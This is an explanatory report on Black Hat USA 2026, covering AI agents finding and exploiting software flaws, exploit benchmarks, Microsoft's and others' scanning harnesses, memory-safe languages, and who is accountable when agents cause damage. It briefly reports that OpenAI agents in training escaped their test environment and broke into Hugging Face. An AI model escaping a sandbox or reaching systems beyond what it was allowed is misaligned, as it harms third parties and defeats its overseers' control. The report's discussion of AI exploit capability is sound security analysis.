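# AI vulnerability discovery and accountability at Black Hat USA 2026

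## The conference and the two questions it raised

Black Hat USA is an annual computer-security conference in Las Vegas. It began in 1997 and now has sister events in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia. Researchers present ways they have broken into systems, and companies sell security products. Two questions came up repeatedly at the 2026 conference, held from August 1 to 6 at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. One was whether AI systems' discovery of large numbers of software flaws would eventually make software safer. The other was who is accountable when an AI system causes damage.

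The first four days were mostly given over to more than 100 training courses. Black Hat had also announced six day-long summits for particular audiences on August 4, including one on AI. The main conference filled the last two days with keynotes and "briefings", the research talks on which the event's reputation rests. Suzy Pallett, Black Hat's president, said in an interview that researchers had sent in thousands of proposals and that a review board separate from the organisers judges each one for authenticity and relevance (Villamil, 2026, *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat*). Besides over 100 briefings, the line-up that Black Hat published in June listed more than 120 sessions sponsored by companies and 89 demonstrations of security tools. The trade hall had more than 400 exhibitors, according to Black Hat's *The Business Hall*.

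Black Hat counted 20,000 verified attendees in 2025. Employers pay for most of them, since a 2026 pass cost between $2,495 and $3,399, about thirty times the price of BSidesLV, a smaller conference in the same city that week. The keynote speakers included David Weston of Microsoft, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University and several senior US officials. OpenAI's security team joined the programme very late.

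In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Amanda Rousseau (2026) counted 35 of the 121 briefings, or 29%, as being about AI. Rousseau wrote for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI systems. The organiser's line-up supports only the approximate total number of briefings. It lists "AI & Autonomous Threats" first among four themes but gives no count by subject. The 29% therefore depends on one vendor's definition of an AI talk, which is broad in places and includes a talk on using a language model to help recover files from ransomware. The mix of talks is more informative than the total. Ten of the talks Rousseau names are about attacking AI agents, and nine are about using language models for work such as finding and exploiting flaws, which is close to the split between the conference's two questions.

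Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 at Black Hat, BSidesLV and DEF CON, a larger hacker convention that follows them. Semgrep sorted the talks from both years by the same 27 topics and found that the share dealing with AI had risen by ten percentage points. Talks on AI in attack doubled from 23 to 47, while talks on AI in defence fell from 19 to 17. These figures pool three events, so Black Hat's own rise could be larger or smaller, and Semgrep sells tools for checking code and sponsored all three. But analysts at Forrester, a research firm, also had the impression that AI's share had grown, and they were displeased to find that it had crowded out critical infrastructure, mobile security and the ordinary ways people get deceived.

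### How a flaw gets from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner forbids. Suppose a small company sells a program that hospitals use to archive scanned letters. Each scanned picture begins with a record of its size. The program sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in without checking that the recorded size is correct. If the recorded size is 1,000 bytes but the picture has 5,000, the other 4,000 bytes overwrite whatever the program had stored in the adjacent memory.

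A researcher reading the code notices the missing check, makes a picture with a false size, and opens it, and the program crashes. That picture is a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. To turn it into an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw, the researcher would have to choose the 4,000 stray bytes so that the program runs commands hidden among them instead of crashing. Anybody able to send the hospital a letter could then run commands on its server. Security people call this remote code execution, and it is about the worst thing a flaw can allow. According to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), half of the vulnerabilities that AI discovers lead to remote code execution.

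If the researcher published the flaw at once, the hospitals would be warned, but so would criminals. The usual course is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately so that it can fix the flaw before the public hears of it. In a 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, 92% of researchers had done this in some form, according to Lawfare. Most did not expect money, but 70% expected regular updates on the maker's progress. Those who went public instead had often done so after the maker stopped answering. At the time of the survey, a maker had to correspond with only a handful of human researchers. A company that has thousands of reports to answer will find it harder to send regular updates.

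Next the flaw gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier, so that the maker, the hospitals and the makers of security tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. Software companies and outside researchers both report to it, according to an analysis of the catalogue by Epoch AI, a research institute. A flaw usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. Under version 3.1, the archive flaw would score 9.8 ("critical") if the program opens incoming letters by itself, and 8.8 ("high") if a clerk has to open them. The score describes the flaw in general and does not account for whether a given hospital's server is reachable from outside.

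The company then writes a patch, a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability. Here, one line that rejects any picture longer than its stated size might be enough. But someone has to check whether the same mistake appears elsewhere in the program, and whether the new line also rejects harmless letters from an old scanner that misstates picture sizes. The company normally publishes the CVE entry when it releases the patch, and attackers can then compare the old and new versions to see exactly which check was missing.

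So each hospital has to install a patch quickly once it is released, because until it does, it is in more danger than before the release. It first has to learn of the update, test it alongside its other systems and find an hour when the archive can be offline. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026: Will vulnerability discovery eventually decline in the AI era?*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET points out that when there are a great many patches, security teams can fall behind and leave systems open, or install patches untested and risk breaking something.

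If a criminal had found the missing check first and exploited it before a fix existed, the flaw would have been a zero-day. The company could have avoided all of this by using a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out a large class of memory-handling errors and would have stopped the stray bytes from being written where they were. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification, though the specification has to include the right requirement.

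AI has so far sped up the beginning of this path much more than the end. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that one autonomous system confirmed 14,090 flaws across 3,915 open source projects within two months, or about 230 a day, and that 99.4% of them had never been reported before. For each flaw, a maintainer, often unpaid, has to read a report and decide what to do. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, told a Black Hat panel that the backlog of flaws awaiting repair was larger than ever before, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. *Black Hat State of Security Vendors*, published by Bruce Schneier (2026), complains that products in the trade hall that only tell customers how bad things are seemed "frustratingly plentiful", when one would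 expect most products to fix things.

### Agents and harnesses

The systems that find flaws at this rate are AI agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's systems. The model on its own only produces text. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, divides its work into steps and checks its results.

Suppose somebody sets an agent to look for flaws in the hospital archive. The harness sends the model the task and a list of the tools it may request. The model replies with a request for the code that handles pictures, and the harness fetches that code and sends it back. They continue this way with other requests, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. At some point the model sends a request to build a picture with a false size and open it. The harness does this in a sandbox, a walled-off copy of the system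 where a crash harms nobody, and returns the result.

That last step matters because language models can describe flaws that do not exist. At Black Hat in 2025, the researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt gave a talk on this problem, citing the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who was overwhelmed by invented reports. Dolan-Gavitt's remedy, as Semgrep summarises it, was to have the harness check the model's claims. When the model claims to have found a way of running its own code on a web page, the harness requires a link that makes a test browser show a pop-up window, and discards the claim if no window appears. A good harness can thus get many more usable findings out of the same model, and a comparison of two models that ignores their harnesses may measure the wrong thing.

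By August 2026 the industry was focused on harnesses, perhaps too much so. Forrester found them "everywhere" at the conference, including at a sponsored lunch titled "The Harness Wars", and expected the best harness to matter more than the smartest model in the second half of the year. The harness also matters to the question of damage, because it determines which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, and people choose those settings.

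### The months before the conference

Much of the alarm at Black Hat went back to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. In the first month of this programme, called Project Glasswing, partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

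It is a startling number, but it covers only the flaws found, not how many of them the partners had patched or how many machines had the patches installed. The plan depended on those later steps, since a head start only helps defenders who use it. It was also unclear how long the head start would last. Schneier wrote in *Entries Tagged "patching"* that Mythos was more capable than many earlier models but not unique, and that later models would outdo it. He still expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because models that get better at writing software should also get better at writing secure software.

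By July the effect had reached ordinary software updates. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times its July 2025 figure, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Chrome's director of engineering attributed the rise to better AI models and the money Google had spent on using them. Microsoft declined to comment, so the evidence that AI caused the rise is stronger for Chrome. Microsoft's monthly totals also need careful reading, because only 208 of the 571 flaws in Anscombe's tally for June were direct Microsoft entries in the catalogue.

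The second question became urgent in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was training escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Anscombe's articles and the meaning of "accountable"

Anscombe wrote three articles about the conference that August for WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site. In one, a general report, Anscombe's highlights were the many discussions of AI-found flaws and OpenAI's account of the breach. Anscombe liked the US officials' keynotes less. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had argued that regulating AI would stifle innovation and could not keep pace with it. Anscombe replied that without some regulation, the limits on using AI stay unclear.

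The other two articles take one question each. In the article on discovery, Anscombe asks whether the current surge in discoveries will make future software safer and suggests, while expressing doubts, that the number of new flaws may peak and then fall. The article on the breach, WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026: What the Hugging Face hack tells us about human responsibility*, calls it a human failure to control the agents involved and rejects the idea of a rogue machine.

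ESET sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in companies following Anscombe's advice to monitor their AI agents and prepare for attackers who put no limits on theirs. But Anscombe also hopes for nearly flawless software, which would presumably reduce the need for ESET's products.

Anscombe wants to hold both the technology and "the humans behind it" accountable. "Accountable" can refer to three separate matters, and people at the conference often shifted between them. For example, the hospital could have an agent install the archive patch, and the agent might find the disk full and delete ten years of letters to make room.

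Several parties could probably have prevented the harm. The hospital's administrator could have withheld permission to delete files, the firm that built the harness could have made it stop and ask before any deletion, and the developer could have trained the model to be more careful. Who must explain what happened is a separate question. The patients will turn to the hospital, which may have no record of why the agent acted as it did, while the harness firm may hold the logs and owe the patients nothing. Who must pay depends on contracts, insurance and law, which can place the cost on a party that could not have prevented the loss.

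Forrester saw the same confusion within organisations, where it was unclear which department was responsible for agents that drift from their instructions. It also found the labels for different kinds of oversight hard to tell apart all week. Anscombe's answer is that people set an agent's tasks and limits, and can switch off a system they do not control. That addresses prevention, but not who owes the hospital's patients an explanation or whose insurer should pay for the lost letters.

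## David Weston's keynote: defence when serious flaws are no longer rare

David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for agentic security, gave the opening keynote on August 5 under the title "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". "Rare" referred to flaws that break a security boundary, which is a barrier between parts of a system. Examples include a login, encryption, the sandbox a browser puts around a web page, and the hypervisor that separates two cloud customers who share a machine. Other protections depend on these boundaries. A hospital's rules about who may read which letters, for example, give no protection if an intruder can take over the machine that enforces them.

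Weston begins by explaining that the industry trusted these barriers because attackers seldom broke them, not because anyone had shown they were free of flaws. Finding a suitable flaw and building an exploit took skilled people a long time, and there were easier ways in. Most attacks began with stolen passwords, phishing or other deception, according to CIO Dive, and attackers who exploited a flaw usually chose one that was already public. "We said we're safe because this is rare and it costs a lot," Weston said in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026).

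AI agents lower the cost of finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Why Comms Teams Should Pay Attention to Black Hat's AI Security Keynote* (2026), a summary by the public relations firm Bospar, both costs are falling to levels last seen in the 1990s. Weston concluded that the two usual strategies, patching fast and detecting and responding to intruders, will become less effective. Both require defenders to react to each move an attacker makes, and attackers are quicker because they have no auditors or compliance rules to satisfy. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Hand-to-hand combat with attackers will cause us to lose in defense." Weston would rather use the productivity that AI gives engineers to build software with fewer flaws.

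### Nine times the volume of March

The main evidence came from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. It was processing about nine times as many flaws a month as in March, and the number was doubling every six weeks. These figures are consistent, because at that rate ninefold growth takes about 19 weeks, or from mid-March to late July. The agreement adds little support, though, since both figures probably describe the same growth curve.

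If the doubling continued for a year, the volume would grow about 400-fold. Weston did not predict that, and said nobody knows whether the trend will continue. A single month is also an unreliable baseline. Microsoft's published July total rose less, growing nearly fivefold from a year earlier.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise means greater danger. Weston linked the rise to the growing use of AI, some of it by Microsoft itself. Black Kite, which sells software for assessing suppliers' security, reports that the AI scanner Weston described in the keynote found more flaws in three months than manual analysis had in the previous twelve. When Microsoft finds a flaw in its own code and patches it before anyone else notices, the count goes up, but customers who install the patch are safer.

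Weston also said that attackers exploit only about 90 flaws a year against real victims, out of the tens of thousands documented. Even if the total were only 20,000, that would be less than half of one percent. He offered the figure as a measure of the old scarcity, which he said AI was now undermining, but it can also be read as evidence against his argument. Attackers already had tens of thousands of flaws to choose from and used very few, so a shortage of flaws can't have been the only thing holding them back. A ninefold increase in supply would change little if turning a flaw into an exploit remained difficult, or if phishing remained easier. The effect of AI therefore depends largely on whether it has also made exploits easier to develop.

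### MDASH and ExploitGym

Weston's own data on this came from the scanner that Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced in May under the codename MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. It directs more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. By May, it had helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, including four critical ones that allow remote code execution. According to Neowin, the agents prepare the code, scan it, check the suspected flaws and remove duplicates before trying to build proofs.

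In his keynote, Weston reported that MDASH had found more than 200 flaws in the kernel of Azure Linux, Microsoft's in-house version of the Linux operating system. The kernel is the core program that controls what all the others may do. An added module then automatically produced proofs of concept for 182 of the flaws, or about nine in ten. According to Black Kite, each proof took an average of 21.5 minutes and cost an average of $3.61, or about $660 for the whole set. Weston said that many of the 182 were fully working exploits, but he gave no exact number.

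He also cited a much lower figure: 157 working exploits from 898 real flaws, or about 17%. It comes from ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built with three other institutions. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) traces its origins to two groups who discovered at a talk that they were planning the same test. (It is also the test that OpenAI was running in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face.)

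In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. It must turn these into an exploit that fetches a secret ordinary users of the program cannot reach. Another AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced the 157 exploits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 120.

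Much of the gap between nine in ten and one in six comes from different definitions of success. ExploitGym gives the agent a proof of concept at the start, while many of Microsoft's 182 cases may have ended with one. The gap is even wider for kernel flaws alone, because Mythos exploited 12 of the 193 and GPT-5.5 exploited 22.

The flaws also differed, because MDASH checks its suspected flaws before it tries to prove them, whereas ExploitGym's collection may include some that nobody could exploit. The benchmark's rules were also strict, giving general coding agents with no special tools one attempt at each flaw and two hours to finish. When Wang and colleagues let Mythos run for six hours, it was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. In the main test, Mythos also reached the secret in another 69 tasks through a flaw other than the assigned one. The benchmark counts those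 as failures, although the exploits would still be useful to a criminal.

Mythos succeeded in the 157 tasks after the researchers had switched off standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. With the defences back on, it succeeded again in only 45 of the 157. Neither 91% nor 17% is therefore the chance that a newly found flaw can be turned into a working exploit against a well-maintained system.

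### What newer models can do

Scores have risen since the keynote. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to approved customers. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It is safer to compare only scores from the same announcement than to conclude from the 17% reported in May that the success rate has nearly tripled. In June, CyberMaterial reported 39.5% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the November figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A change in test conditions seems a more likely explanation than the newer model being so much worse.

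A more direct test of Weston's claim about the kernel came a day before the release. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run, costing $1.2 million, in which its agents found and validated 948 Linux kernel flaws and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets anyone who can already run a program on a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would still need a way in. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948, or 55%. That was nearly six times as many exploits as the 166 an earlier OpenAI model built in the same harness, although Forrester's analysts had left Black Hat expecting the best harness to matter more than the smartest model.

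*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,280 per flaw. That is about 350 times Microsoft's $3.61 for a proof of concept, though OpenAI's spending also covered the search and the patches. It is still very little to pay for full control of a Linux machine, and it supports Weston's central claim better than anything in his keynote did.

So does a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the best result was one model's success against a small, weakly defended network.

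There is also newer evidence that fast patching is becoming less effective. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed between the public fix and the update. Mozilla has to shorten that period because users have no way to do so.

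Weston's case against detection is weaker. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to look around, copy files or create accounts, and a hospital can notice that without knowing which flaw the intruder used. More flaws make intrusions more frequent, but that does not by itself make them harder to detect. Detection would fail if agents worked faster than the people watching for them could respond. This is plausible, but Weston's figures on flaws and exploits do not measure how fast either side works.

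### Memory-safe languages and formal verification

Weston said that about 70% of flaws are mistakes in handling memory, and that safer languages such as Rust could eliminate them. The flaw in the hospital's letter archive is one of these mistakes. A lot of older software is written in C, which leaves size checks to the programmer. Rust programs normally keep track of the length of each block of memory and check every access against it. Rust's compiler, which translates the code into a program, also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that might use a piece after the program has released it, which is another common mistake in C.

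The archive might still crash, but nobody could run commands on the hospital's server that way. Rust does not prevent logic errors. If the programmer forgot to check whether a clerk may open a given patient's letters, the Rust version would show them to the clerk just as the C version would.

Weston's own numbers allow a rough estimate of how much memory safety would help. If memory errors made up 70% of the flaws reaching Microsoft and all of them vanished overnight, the volume would drop from nine times the March level to 2.7 times. If the remainder kept doubling every six weeks, it would be back at nine times in about ten weeks. The remaining flaws would include fewer that let an attacker take over a machine, so the benefit would be greater than the drop in volume suggests, but memory safety alone would not keep the number of flaws down.

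For the errors that remain, Weston recommended formal verification of the most critical boundaries. Testing tries a program on some inputs, perhaps a thousand pictures of various sizes, while a formal proof covers every possible input. Somebody first writes a mathematical specification, for example that no clerk can open a letter without permission for that patient. A tool then checks a proof that the code satisfies it. A failed proof often points to the case the programmer overlooked.

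But if the specification omits the nightly backup, anyone who can reach the backup may be able to read all the letters, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and the software underneath. Proofs have traditionally taken specialists so long that few companies attempted them. Weston said that agents had greatly increased Microsoft's output of this work. He said the work had exposed one flaw in code that had passed every test and expert review, and that the flaw would have been "pretty catastrophic" in a released product. Weston did not name the product in SiliconANGLE's account, and one case can't show how often verification is worth the effort.

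The remedy also has support outside Microsoft. In NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, the computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue that neither guardrails on AI models nor automated patching will be enough. They recommend memory-safe languages, formal verification, and sandboxing, which limits the damage when a program fails anyway.

### Google's figures and the cost of old code

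The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Google. Weston said that memory errors made up roughly 75% of the flaws in Google's software in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) and covers only the Android operating system. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw increased.

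Google had found only one memory flaw in the roughly 5 million lines of Rust that Android contained by then, and it caught that flaw before release. Google's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. The Rust flaw was possible because programmers can mark sections of Rust as "unsafe" and do things there that the compiler can't check, which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If they were as error-prone as the older code, they would contain around 200 flaws. The comparison is somewhat biased in Rust's favour, since people have had many more years to find flaws in the C code. Google's data also stop before the wave of AI discoveries in 2026. But it would take a great many undiscovered flaws to close the gap.

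Google did this mostly by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code as it was. The new code took no longer to produce. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and Google withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Keeping the old code made sense because people gradually find and fix its flaws. Google (2024) estimated that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. If the decline is exponential, as Google assumes, the flaws in code that isn't rewritten halve every 1.7 to 2.8 years. A company that stops adding new memory errors can therefore expect its total number of them to fall without rewriting everything.

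AI may weaken this reasoning. Anthropic says that many of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Google's curve reflects how quickly people found flaws with the tools they had, but not how many they missed, and an agent that searches old code cheaply and thoroughly will find some of those. Android also had a large company behind it and years to make the change. The small firm that sells the letter archive may have one programmer who understands its twenty-year-old C code, and the hospitals that buy the archive cannot rewrite it at all. The hospitals can still do what Weston called reducing the attack surface, for instance by making sure nobody can reach the archive from the internet.

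Weston acknowledged that cost has been part of the difficulty, and he hopes AI will lower it. He pointed to RustAssistant, a Microsoft Research project that uses language models to fix errors that stop Rust code from compiling. CIO Dive also mentions TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to convert old C code into Rust automatically. Neither example included a figure for the cost of converting a large program and checking that it still behaves as before. The checking could easily be the larger part of that cost, since hospitals may depend on undocumented quirks of the archive, and Rust rewrites can have bugs of their own, as Yan Shoshitaishvili's keynote showed.

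Microsoft also stands to gain from the alarm. *Microsoft unveils MDASH to find Windows security flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a small group of customers was already trying MDASH in a private preview in May, and Microsoft describes the work behind it as turning research into a product for businesses. The success rate and the $3.61 therefore also serve as advertising for a scanner. The advice to write safer software is less self-serving, because much of Windows is old C and C++ code and Microsoft would have to follow the advice at great expense. The company also still promotes the strategy that Weston expects to lose. In the post that announced the keynote, Microsoft invited the audience to its booth, where it was promoting a managed service for detecting and responding to attacks.

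## Yan Shoshitaishvili's keynote: what students found with older models

Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University, gave the second day's keynote, "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age". He described what he and a group of undergraduates had done with AI models that were no longer the best available.

The students looked for flaws in the Linux kernel and compared their results with those in a June Washington Post article, which reported that Claude Mythos had found 479 there. According to Anscombe's account of the talk in WeLiveSecurity, earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models found about 300. The team thought Mythos had done better because of the workflow around it, so they built similar workflows into three GPT models, and the count rose to about 600. When they added the properties of previously known flaws, the count reached about 1,000, roughly twice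 the Mythos figure.

Anscombe writes that the team "trained" the models on these properties. That could mean retraining, which changes the model itself, or just describing old flaws in the instructions, which almost anyone could do. Either should help, because programmers tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If one driver in the kernel releases memory and then keeps using it, other drivers written in the same style may do so too. Asking a model whether a function uses memory after releasing it is also a much narrower task than asking whether anything is wrong with the function.

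### Model against harness

Taken at face value, the results show that the workflow doubled the number of flaws the older models found, and the known flaws added another two-thirds. If so, withholding Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than the 479 flaws suggested, at least in finding flaws, because a team of students using models already available could find more than Mythos did.

The comparison was not controlled, though. Nobody ran Mythos in the students' workflow, so we don't know how many flaws the stronger model would have found with the same help. Anscombe gives no figures for time or money, and searching the same code a second and third time may turn up more flaws even if nothing else changes. It is also unclear whether the first 300 flaws came from the same three models as the later 600. If they came from fewer, adding models may explain some of the increase.

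OpenAI's November run on the kernel comes closer to isolating the effect of the model, because the harness stayed the same while the number of exploits rose nearly sixfold. That is a bigger gain than the students got from their workflow, but it is a gain in working exploits, which are harder to produce than findings.

Better models also seem to need less help. In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, found that language models could identify real problems but needed a lot of structure even on small ones. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finding kernel flaws with far less structure, according to *A flood of useful security reports* (2026). Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's ordinary coding agent with little preparation and found several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. One was 23 years old, and Carlini had never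 found a flaw of this type before, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Older Claude models found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 did, according to InfoQ (2026).

A good harness can therefore make up for a somewhat weaker model, but probably not for a much weaker one. It remains useful as models improve, since whoever has the best model can also put it in the best harness.

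### Why speakers designed the workflows by hand

Calpouzos (2026), in *Major Themes at Black Hat 2026*, writes that everyone who had found something worth presenting had directed the AI through a handmade workflow that imitated how they would have done the job themselves. This differs from the approach the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted in April, when he wrote that a lot of important research would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*).

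One reason is the kernel's size. It has about 40 million lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, far more than a model can take in at once. Someone has to decide how to divide it up, which parts an attacker can reach and what to look for in each. An experienced researcher has a procedure for this, such as starting where outside data enters the program and following it to an operation that could do damage.

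Sometimes the procedure comes from knowledge of the product. Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, describes a DEF CON talk about analysing the software inside Bluetooth chips. The speakers used the Bluetooth specification to work out which features the software had to include, and gave these to the model as "waypoints" to find in unlabelled code. They then compared its answers with code they already understood and improved the instructions.

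The other reason is false findings. Nearly everyone Calpouzos had heard got a lot of nonsense from the AI at first and had to adjust their workflow. One speaker's agent kept returning to the same false finding until the speaker gave it a "placebo", fake data that it accepted before moving on. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 also needed people to direct the models and check the results.

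The speakers' agreement doesn't prove that a handmade workflow is necessary. Black Hat's reviewers look for new research and would probably reject a talk whose whole method was one sentence typed into a coding agent. Carlini's results suggest that a method almost that simple already worked in the spring.

### NOVA: 14,090 flaws in two months

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used its NOVA system to confirm 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects. It published the results two days before Shoshitaishvili spoke. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes a harness that runs several models from different developers and involves no human until a final review.

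For each project, one agent chooses a search strategy. Others read the code in parallel and rank possible flaws. The harness gives them specific questions, such as whether user-supplied data can reach a command that deletes files, and records which code paths they have ruled out. Without this structure, Zou writes, a single model produces too much noise and still misses whole parts of the program. Other agents then write a proof of concept for each promising candidate, and the system replays it in a clean environment to check that the flaw triggers. More agents try to refute the finding before it counts as verified.

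"Confirmed" therefore means that a flaw passed NOVA's own tests, not that the project's maintainers agreed it was one. This distinction matters more for NOVA than for older automated tools, which were mostly fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for a crash, which is hard to dispute. Only 8% of NOVA's findings were the kind fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were access-control mistakes, where a replay can show that a user read a file but not whether the maintainers meant to allow it.

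The claim that 99.4% of the flaws were new is based on a comparison with public records, in which Unit 42 found matches for 85 of its findings. Some of the others may also have been known already, because public records would not include flaws that had been reported privately and were still awaiting a fix.

The flaws were also unevenly spread. In Zou's figures by programming language, 82 projects, about 2% of the total, accounted for 57% of the findings. The 17 projects written in PHP, a language for websites, averaged about 161 findings each, while the 2,197 in JavaScript or TypeScript averaged 1.3. Much of the repair work therefore falls on a few large projects, and a headline about thousands of vulnerable projects would be misleading.

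Some findings may also share a cause. Programs often include packages written by others, and a flaw in one package can expose every program that uses it. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in such packages and 4,141 places where another program could reach one of these flaws. Zou does not make clear how many of those places are included in the 14,090. If some are, fixing one package could remove several findings, though each program would still have to adopt the new version.

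Even so, the speed is impressive. Zou compares it with OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which took about seven years to help find and fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects. But that figure counts flaws that were fixed, while NOVA's total counts flaws found. NOVA produces candidate patches that people still have to review.

The study's most useful result for judging the Arizona State experiment is that, in a smaller test on 14 projects, different models found mostly different flaws. The model with the most findings found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The model with the fewest found 139, including 93 that no other model found. A team that goes from one model to three could therefore find many more flaws without improving its workflow. Some of the difference may be due to chance, though, because the same model can find different flaws on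 different runs, and Zou gives no results for repeated runs of one model. Either way, the small overlap implies that these projects contained many more flaws than any one search found.

The same article promotes a new Palo Alto Networks service that blocks attacks on a flaw at the network level before the software's maker has released a patch. The company has a commercial interest here, because a large number of unpatched flaws is the best argument for buying the service.

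### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

The students' result is relevant to a question that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) left open in June. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

There was clear evidence that Mythos was ahead on exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In a test Anthropic ran itself, with some of Firefox's defences removed, Mythos and Opus 4.6 each had 250 attempts at turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Mythos succeeded 181 times and Opus twice, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

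The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Among 21 large software organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later found that the June number was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the Mythos announcement. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even if the model is no better. No good benchmark measured discovery alone.

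Epoch's most telling case is curl, which several AI scanners had examined before Mythos did. Mythos reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos outperformed earlier tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves reviewers time.

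The Arizona State result supports the view that older models could have found many of the same flaws if somebody had put in the effort. NOVA does too, since nearly every model Unit 42 tested, including models anyone can download, found real flaws. Restricting access to the strongest model was therefore more likely to delay people in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

### What the counts leave out

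A total of 1,000 is not necessarily a better result than 479, because the totals come from different teams, probably at different times, and nobody has published a comparison of the lists. The students may have found most of the flaws that Mythos found or hardly any of them.

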